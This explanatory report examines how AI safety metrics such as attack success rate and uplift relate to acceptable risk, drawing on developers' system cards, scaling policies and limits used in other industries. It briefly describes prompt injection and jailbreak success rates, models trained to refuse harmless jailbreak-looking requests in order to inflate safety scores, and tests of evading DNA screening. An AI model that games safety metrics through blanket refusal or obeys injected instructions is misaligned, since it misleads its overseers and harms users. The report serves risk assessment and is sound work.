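# Linking safety metric values to acceptable risk levels

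## What it would mean for a safety metric to be good enough

A safety metric is a number meant to indicate how safe an AI model is, measured on the model itself or on the safeguards around it. One example is the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers instead of refusing. Developers publish such numbers when they release a model, and researchers use them to show that one safety technique works better than another.

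Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system also needs to know what value the metric must reach. Testing the model is not enough to determine this value. A score that is ample for one use can be dangerously inadequate for another, because the required value also depends on how often the system will face the situation the test imitates, how much harm a failure would do, and how much harm the decision-maker will accept.

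Four metrics recur in this report. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts to get forbidden behaviour from a model that succeed. Explained variance is used for interpretability methods, which are tools for working out what a neural network does internally. It is the share of the variation in the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that the method reproduces. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is used in experiments where a weak supervisor trains a stronger model. It is the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and a fully trained strong model that the training method closes. Uplift is how much more likely or more able someone is to cause a harm with an AI system than without it. People without the system still have other tools, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures the advantage over search engines, open documents and ordinary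 software.

These numbers differ greatly in how directly they relate to harm. A successful attack is the kind of event that could hurt somebody. Explained variance mostly describes the tool researchers use to study a model, and they could double it without changing the model.

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, rather than the one in ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects. The EU AI Act also defines risk by probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Acceptable risk is then the probability and severity of harm that the decision-maker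 is willing to tolerate.

### Better scores, pass marks and required values

"This model scores better", "this model passed" and "this model is safe enough" are separate claims that each need their own evidence, but people often move from one to the next without it.

A better score on a safety metric shows only relative safety. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. Across the eight models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. A model that gave unsafe responses 12% of the time under attack would be safer than average, but this comparison wouldn't show whether 12% was tolerable.

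Even an improved safety score can mislead. Three of the larger models in the test gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Robustness is one possible reason, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised prompts, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what they asked for. A developer can improve a model's safety score by training it to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

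*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research team whose new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for an older one. To conclude that the new jailbreak is superior, the team must show that both rates estimate the same quantity and that the measurements are valid. This is difficult because the judge of success may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model, and the judgements of all three are imperfect proxies for the harmful behaviour that the team cares about.

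A pass mark is the value an organisation uses in practice to decide that a test has been passed. It may rest on a careful argument, or on a round number that everyone involved would accept. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) judged that the leading AI companies had set their capability thresholds, meaning limits on what a model can do, ad hoc and with limited justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar view of one developer's safety framework, scoring it 25% on whether risk modelling supports its thresholds. It also asked for more detail on why meeting the safeguard thresholds would keep the remaining risk below the developer's tolerance.

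The required value is the value of the metric at which estimated risk equals acceptable risk. It is calculated from the acceptable risk and a description of how harm would come about, so an organisation cannot choose it freely. The result may be inconveniently strict, or so lax that the test hardly matters. A pass mark set without this calculation would equal the required value only by luck.

In the standard risk-management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before any analysis, and later compares its results with them. A team that looks at the score first and then asks whether it feels acceptable will find it hard to avoid setting the pass mark just below whatever the model achieved.

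### From a score to a yearly loss

A chain of estimates connects a metric to a risk. It begins with the score on the test, from which someone estimates how often the system will fail in real use. Multiplying that failure rate by exposure, the number of times a year that the deployed system meets the situation the metric tests, gives the harmful events to expect each year. Multiplying again by the average damage per event gives expected harm, and that is the quantity to compare with acceptable risk. In the notation of Anterola and colleagues, the middle of the chain is a product of three terms:

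$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the expected harm per success. They calculate this separately for each route to harm, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the differences. An attack success rate helps estimate $P_{\text{success}}$, but not $N$ or $h$.

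Two hypothetical services show how much the other terms matter. One is a shop's chatbot, which attackers try to manipulate into issuing vouchers. The other is a software company's assistant, which has access to customers' payment accounts. Suppose that both have an ASR of 1% and, for simplicity, that real attacks succeed at the same rate.

| Invented figures | Voucher chatbot | Payments assistant |
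|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Damage per success | $100 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $100 million |

The two systems have the same ASR, but their losses differ by a factor of 10,000. If both owners can tolerate an expected loss of $1 million a year, any ASR is acceptable for the voucher chatbot, because it would stay within that limit even if every attack succeeded. The payments assistant would stay within the limit only if no more than 100 in a million attacks succeeded, so its ASR would have to fall from 1% to 0.01%. Whether an ASR of 1% is safe enough therefore depends on the other values in the table.

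An expected loss of $100 million could come from 10,000 thefts of $10,000 each, or from a one-in-ten chance of a single disaster costing $1 billion. Few people would regard these as the same risk, which is one reason to keep probability and severity separate for as long as possible when stating what is acceptable.

When Anthropic announced safeguards for a version of its Claude model that operates a web browser, it reported how well they worked against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email to get the model to obey them. An automated attacker with 100 attempts at each test environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% of the time once the company had added its newest safeguards. Anthropic called this a significant improvement but wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". That seems right for an assistant that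 reads people's email. But Anthropic didn't estimate in the announcement how many attacks users face or how much harm a successful one does, so a reader cannot work out what rate would have been low enough.

Scores have since fallen further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a later model, Opus 5, succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. On a more general prompt injection test from the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anyone applying the chain to Opus 5 would have to use zero, 2% or some third figure, depending on which test most resembles the attacks the deployed system will face.

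Most of the difficulty lies in linking a score to a harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, and become risks only through what attackers do with them and how well their targets defend themselves. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, how often and with what damage. Without one, according to the paper, a benchmark is most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and provides little information about how likely or consequential its use would be. The paper also warns that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, which it considers rarely justified. The invented table makes the same assumption. If one attack in ten on the payments assistant started to succeed, other attackers would hear about it, and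 the number of attacks would not stay at a million.

### Which thresholds for which level of risk

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, asks which metrics should measure how well safeguards work, and "what thresholds can we set on those metrics for a given risk level". The question takes the level of risk as given and makes the threshold depend on it. The institute wants developers to tie thresholds to measurements in this way so that they can make decisions about releasing a model openly, and others can see how the test results led to those decisions. The institute and outside collaborators give a partial answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough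 in a given use, and this example sets out how a developer could argue that risk stays below a chosen limit.

Most existing safety tests do not produce numbers that fit easily into such an argument. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with scoring rules that let anyone compare models. They searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related keyword in the title or abstract, then checked by hand that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. They classified the papers in batches until new batches stopped revealing new kinds of practice, which happened after about 160 papers, and continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each classification.

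Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) use a proportion as their main or only metric, based on a binary outcome such as harmful or harmless, biased or unbiased, or attack succeeded or failed. Severity is half of the definition of risk, but only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of it. Only 14 of those, about one in fifteen of all the benchmarks, have a scale with a principled basis, such as earlier research, an industry standard or an AI usage policy. The scales of the other 22 are based on the authors' judgement or on labels that a language model produced, or have no stated basis.

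Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They read until nothing new turned up, which works better for finding the range of practices in a field than for estimating how common each practice is. Their definition of safety also includes fairness, bias and privacy, so the 79% may not hold for the narrower group of benchmarks on weapons or cyberattacks. But only 36 of the 210 benchmarks grade severity at all, so the general picture would hold even if many of the benchmarks were miscounted.

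The review also found weakness in the first step, which uses a test score to estimate the failure rate in real use. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model replies to a single message, whereas a real attacker can continue the conversation. Few benchmark designers have checked whether their scores are proportional to harm. In the review's example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users. Yu and colleagues propose formulas for converting scores into exposure and legal liability, but these require figures from outside the benchmark.

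A pass/fail rate can still be useful for this purpose if the benchmark reports a separate rate for each kind of harm, because a risk analyst can then attach exposure and severity to each one. Averaging the rates together removes that information. Yu and colleagues make this complaint about HarmBench, a widely used test of attacks on language models that reports one success rate across very different kinds of harm. The MLCommons figure of 18.65% has the same drawback. It averages results from 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, so defamation counts as much as indiscriminate weapons. Maple and colleagues also report results by hazard, and an analyst who wanted to estimate harm would have to start from those eleven rates rather than the overall figure.

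## How AI developers set their pass marks today

AI companies usually release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model and reports its safety tests. Some cards also give the scores that would have worried the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives such a score for most of its tests of dangerous abilities, often with a short reason. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the card is now mainly useful as history.

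Anthropic ran these tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 the policy consisted largely of rules that required Anthropic to apply a stricter package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a capability threshold. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No single test measures that ability, so Anthropic ran many tests and set a separate pass mark for most of them. A low score is reassuring, because the tests measure what a model could do for an attacker.

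Most of the tests were "rule-out" evaluations, meaning that if a model scores below the mark, the company can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. A "rule-in" evaluation has a higher mark, and a model that reaches it probably has the ability. One pair of long virology tasks had both marks. A score under 50% ruled the ability out, a score over 80% ruled it in, and a score in between meant that more testing was needed.

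### Where the marks come from

The marks in the card have five different origins.

| Origin of the mark | Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert score | Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the mark |
| Previous model's score | Creative biology questions | On a par with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Round number | 42 hard software problems | More than 50% solved | 16.6 solved on average (40%) |
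| Expert judgement | Conversations with biosecurity specialists | No number, only a written report | Substantially more risk in some steps |
| Threat analysis | Bioweapons planning trial | Uplift up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |

An expert's score is easy to explain, but it has no fixed relation to harm. Nobody has shown that a novice becomes dangerous when their chatbot matches an average virologist on a written test. The developer also has to decide how much of the test the model must match. On a set of four laboratory-biology tests, Anthropic required human-level performance on all four. Opus 4 missed the mark because it reached that level on three but fell well short on the fourth, which involved reading figures. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, the model had to match or beat experts on more than 80%, meaning at least 27. This mark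 combines an expert score with a round percentage. Opus 4 matched or beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

Round numbers can have some reasoning behind them. Anthropic's threshold for autonomous work required a model to reliably complete a majority of the tasks that would take a junior engineer two to eight hours, and "a majority" became 50% on the software test. But 50% came from that wording, not from an estimate of the real-world effects of a model solving 22 of the 42 problems instead of 21. The problems were also somewhat easier than the wording suggests, since the selection rule was that each should take more than one hour.

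Anthropic acknowledged that the creative biology test had no clear passing score. It expected a model that scored low to be of little help in designing new weapons, but did not know how to interpret a high score. The test also had no finished human baseline. Its makers guessed that experts would score about 10%, which Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded. Anthropic therefore compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 and treated similar scores as weak evidence of safety. It did not use the test as strong evidence because a series of small increases could hide the crossing of an important threshold, which it called a "frog-boiling effect".

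Even where the marks were explicit, Anthropic did not decide by them alone. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two virology tasks, which put it above the rule-in mark on one of them, yet Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Both scores were below the rule-in mark, as Anthropic noted, but they were also above the rule-out mark. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards based on the evidence as a whole.

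### The bioweapons planning trial

The planning trial is the most interesting case because Anthropic attributed its pass marks to an analysis of the threat. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

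The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Dividing the second score by the first gives the uplift, which Anthropic reported as 2.53×. (The rounded scores give 2.52×.) According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep risk at acceptable levels, while 5× or more would create significant additional risk. With a control score of 25%, those marks correspond to these scores:

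$$2.8 \times 25\% = 70\% \qquad\qquad 5 \times 25\% = 125\%$$

Opus 4's result was 7 percentage points below the acceptable limit, but the stated error was 13 points. The control score was also uncertain. If the control group's true average had been 20%, Opus 4's score of 63% would have meant an uplift of 3.15×, which is over the limit.

Another problem is that the upper mark of 5× may have been impossible to reach in this trial. If 100% is the highest possible score, no group could have scored more than 4× the control score. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI pointed this out soon after the card appeared, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They noted that 5× would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the card did not give the range. Anthropic also offered an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define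 raw uplift. Ho and Berg's best guess was that it meant the difference between the two scores divided by the assisted score, which would make 0.8 the same mark as 5×, because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. If it meant the simple difference between the scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%, which is also impossible if scores stop at 100%.

A ratio has this weakness whenever the score has a ceiling, because a higher control score lowers the maximum possible uplift. If the control group had averaged 36%, which is within its stated error, a perfect score with Claude would have been an uplift of just under 2.8×. Any model would then have counted as acceptable, however much it helped.

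Although 2.53× was on the acceptable side of the limit, Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and several outside testers said that Opus 4's behaviour was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic regarded written plans as a weak proxy for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that the model was below the threshold. It could not do so, and therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Sonnet 4's uplift in the same trial was 1.70×, which Anthropic judged to be below the threshold.

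The 2.8× mark is the closest thing in the card to a required value, because Anthropic tied it to an acceptable level of risk. But outsiders cannot check it. Ho and Berg could not tell where the marks came from, and the grading rubric was not public. Some secrecy is reasonable in this field, but they argued that it doesn't explain every omission, since a developer could give the range of possible scores without helping anyone build a weapon.

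Ho and Berg's criticism applied even more strongly to other companies. They examined eight developers and found that none of the biological evaluations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had its own clear pass mark. As far as they could tell, four of the eight had released no information on whether they had run such evaluations. They also argued that a bad score on the common tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous, because the tests leave out much of what makes the real task difficult, including hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying the stricter safeguards, because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

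### What happens when models pass the marks

Models often exceed the marks set for these tests. One programming task from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, requires an AI agent to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic's rule-out mark was success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%, and Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. It also called the virology question test saturated, because the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' score of 22.1%.

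Ho and Berg thought the second description was probably a mistake. The best score they knew of was 43.8%, so the test could still distinguish better models from worse ones. But the experts' average no longer worked as a rule-out mark. A company can respond by finding a harder test, setting a higher mark and justifying it, or accepting that it can no longer rule out the ability. Retiring the test without doing any of these would only remove an inconvenient result. With Opus 4, Anthropic accepted that it could no longer rule out the ability in biology, and applied stricter safeguards.

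Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still uses several of the old numbers, but now as "benchmarks of notable capability". The mark for the virology tasks is still 0.80, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. The mark for the virology questions is still the expert average of 0.221, and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Neither result triggers a decision by itself. Anthropic already treats models at this level as able to help with known biological weapons and applies ASL-3 safeguards to them, so it has less need to determine exactly whether the model has crossed that threshold.

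One pass mark seems to have become more lenient. Both cards include a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that could be assembled into a virus while evading DNA suppliers' screening. In 2025, a model counted as close to the threshold if its designs could get past at least one screening method and meet most of the criteria for assembly. The 2026 card has two concern levels, and the lower one, "low concern", requires success for all ten target pathogens on at least one screening method. Opus 5 succeeded for seven, so it did not reach "low concern", though under the 2025 wording it would apparently have been close to the threshold. There may be good reasons for the change. Anthropic is not confident that differences on this test reflect differences in real ability. But a reader who saw only the 2026 result would be more reassured than one who knew both definitions.

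Whether Opus 5 could help create novel weapons was harder to decide, and Anthropic relied on comparison and judgement. The card reports two newer tests from a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics. In one, models analyse and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic set marks at the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants and at the best participant's score. Opus 5 exceeded the first mark. In the other, it exceeded the mark by doing better than a specialised protein model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, mainly because it judged a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, to be more capable in this area.

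Part of the evidence was a small experiment in which the models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, where it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are not much evidence, and Anthropic noted that it had not done these experiments at scale. It also ran no trials with human participants for Opus 5, arguing that the model did not extend the frontier beyond Mythos 5. In 2025, the comparison with an earlier model was weak evidence from one test, but it had now become a central part of the argument. Such a comparison can show that a new model adds little to the existing risk, but the existing risk still needs its own assessment.

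### From if-then thresholds to risk reports

The change in the cards follows a longer change in the policy. The first RSP, from 2023, required evaluations specified in advance and a sixfold buffer meant to keep a model from reaching a dangerous level between rounds of tests. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives three reasons: predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and evaluation science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. The revised policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of passes on particular tests.

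Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic had found its thresholds more ambiguous than expected, and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that risk was low, but the results did not show that risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

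The new policy keeps capability thresholds but calls for developers to make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, rather than setting a fixed list of safeguards for each future level. It also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that brings together its models' capabilities, threat models, safeguards and remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

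The thresholds themselves have kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, in July, the threshold was met if either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automated research. The doubling is measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. The threshold would not be met if AI were speeding up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

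Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report expresses its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from very low to low. It attributed the change, in a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. On automated research, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, though Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it otherwise would.

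A rating can also change without any change in a model's scores. Anthropic disclosed in its report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for a group of users from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes how Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. No capability test would have caught the missing filters, which is a point in favour of reports that consider the safeguards and the model together.

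### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of dangerous capability, one of which is biology and chemistry, and has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI's High, Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold and Google DeepMind's first Critical Capability Level were similar in biology, with all three describing meaningful help for people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. OpenAI's Critical corresponds roughly to help for well-resourced experts.

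These are descriptions of abilities, so someone still has to decide which test results count as reaching them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. Much as Anthropic had with Opus 4, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the capability, without having to establish that the model had it.

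Safeguards raise the same problem. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance and so committed OpenAI to little. Without a stated level, "sufficiently" could mean that one attacker in a hundred gets through, or one in a million.

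In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document has a section on determining whether a risk is acceptable and sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

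Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed numbers in its Frontier Safety Framework, at least for how often it tests models. In an earlier version, the company aimed to run new evaluations for every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. According to Ho and Berg, by June 2025 the updated version still emphasised regular testing but seemed to have dropped those figures.

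### Judgement or fixed numbers

The developers have a serious case for relying on judgement. A mark set two years ago would refer to tests that current models passed long ago, and the planning trial shows that even a mark based on threat analysis can turn out to be impossible to reach. If crossing a fixed threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company also has a reason not to declare that it has crossed. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, discuss this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their review of version 3.0. They were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably, partly because they would rather a company were honest about its constraints than retain promises it would not follow.

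An obvious objection is that a pass mark chosen after the result does not constrain the developer. Williams and Freund worried in particular that Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also noted that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

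Outside review could help by checking the quality of a developer's argument. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report arguing that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. But a critical review doesn't have the force of a failed test, because under Anthropic's policy its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

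Anthropic's judgement has not always favoured the company. Its planning trial for Opus 4 gave an acceptable result, but it chose stricter safeguards anyway. Opus 5 exceeded several benchmarks of notable capability, and Anthropic judged that the model was still below the threshold for novel weapons. Both decisions may have been right, but the first is much easier for an outsider to trust because Anthropic overrode its own test result against its own interest.

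When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to give companies and governments a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

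The score on the first question depends on what other tools can do at the time, and a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

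This improves on an attack success rate that counts every success equally, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A deployer would still need estimates of exposure and damage to turn a level into a yearly risk.

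## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect estimate of a system's yearly harm, its deployer would still have to decide whether that harm was acceptable. If the estimate were one serious incident every thousand years, no further testing could show whether that rate was tolerable. Somebody has to choose a limit, and a reasonable choice depends on what people gain from the system and who would suffer if it failed.

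Engineers usually phrase the problem as "how safe is safe enough?" In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it by looking at the risks that society already accepted. He compared the death rates of activities with their benefits and concluded that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. This approach, known as revealed preferences, treats past behaviour as a guide to what people want. That is fair only if people knew the risks and could have refused them. Starr's result suggests a strict standard for AI misuse, since most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk.

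### Where a tolerance can come from

The easiest way to set a limit is to copy an existing one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looked at limits in industries including aviation, nuclear power and shipping, and found that most regulators appear to have borrowed theirs from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

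Precedents for the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, one in a million is acceptable, while under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, one in a billion is unacceptable. A developer could therefore find a precedent for almost any figure it preferred.

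Weighing costs against benefits is more principled, but few regulators seem to have done it systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit to society, measured by company revenue, would justify one expected death. They used aviation as the model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue would miss many of the benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

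Cost-benefit analysis could also justify any risk if the benefit were large enough. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) deals with this by combining methods. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes three regions of risk. In the top region, the regulator rules out the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the bottom region, it usually asks for further measures only if they are reasonably practicable. In between, people tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, but whoever creates it must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues explain that this typically means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

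Another approach is to compare the risk with what it would be without AI. This suits harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, because it excludes crimes that would have happened anyway. The comparison only determines which harms to count, so someone still has to decide how large an increase is tolerable.

Finally, the public can decide how much risk is acceptable, and its decision may differ from what the statistics would suggest. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The past risk of death from such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved formal licensing for sites such as explosives factories and nuclear plants. But when the authorities proposed licensing commercial providers of adventure activities, respondents to a public consultation supported the proposal, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE uses the case to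 show that public concern can outweigh calculations of individual risk and cost. An AI developer that relied only on expected deaths could similarly misjudge what the public would accept.

### Limits in other industries

The best-known limits come from fields with decades of experience, though each field counts something different.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* covers changes to licensed nuclear plants. Its two main measures are how often an accident would damage the reactor core and how often one would cause a large early release of radioactivity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a limit for each "failure condition", such as the loss of a particular function. The UK limits in HSE's document apply to one person's risk of death.

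Functional safety is the engineering of automatic protection, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The international standard, IEC 61508, grades these systems by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). According to the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, a SIL 1 system may fail dangerously at most once in every 10 times it has to act. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, down to one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

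| Field | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
| US nuclear power | Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor per year |
| Civil aviation | Failure that kills several people | About 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour, for each failure condition |
| Functional safety (SIL 4) | Protection fails when needed | 1 in 10,000 | Per demand |
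| UK health and safety | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Per person per year |
| UK health and safety | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year |

The aviation limit looks 100,000 times stricter than the limit for core damage, but the units are different. Suppose that a country has 100 reactors and that its airlines fly 10 million hours a year. If every reactor were exactly at its limit, the country could expect this much core damage:

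$$100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.01 \text{ events per year}$$

One aircraft failure condition exactly at its limit would give the same result:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.01 \text{ events per year}$$

Both limits would allow one event per century. But an aircraft has many possible failure conditions, and if there were 100 of them, all at the limit, the country could expect one catastrophe every year. The events also differ in severity, since core damage might kill nobody.

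A per-person risk limit doesn't account for how many people are exposed. If 1,000 members of the public each faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, there would be one death every ten years on average. If a million people faced the same risk, there would be an average of 100 deaths a year.

The same problem would arise if an AI company borrowed aviation's "one in a billion" without its unit. A service that handled a billion conversations a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in each, would average one disaster a day. SIL figures are most similar to an attack success rate, because both measure failures per occasion. Engineers also work out the SIL they need instead of picking one that looks respectable. According to the International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia, they first analyse the hazards and risks, then set a target level for the protection system.

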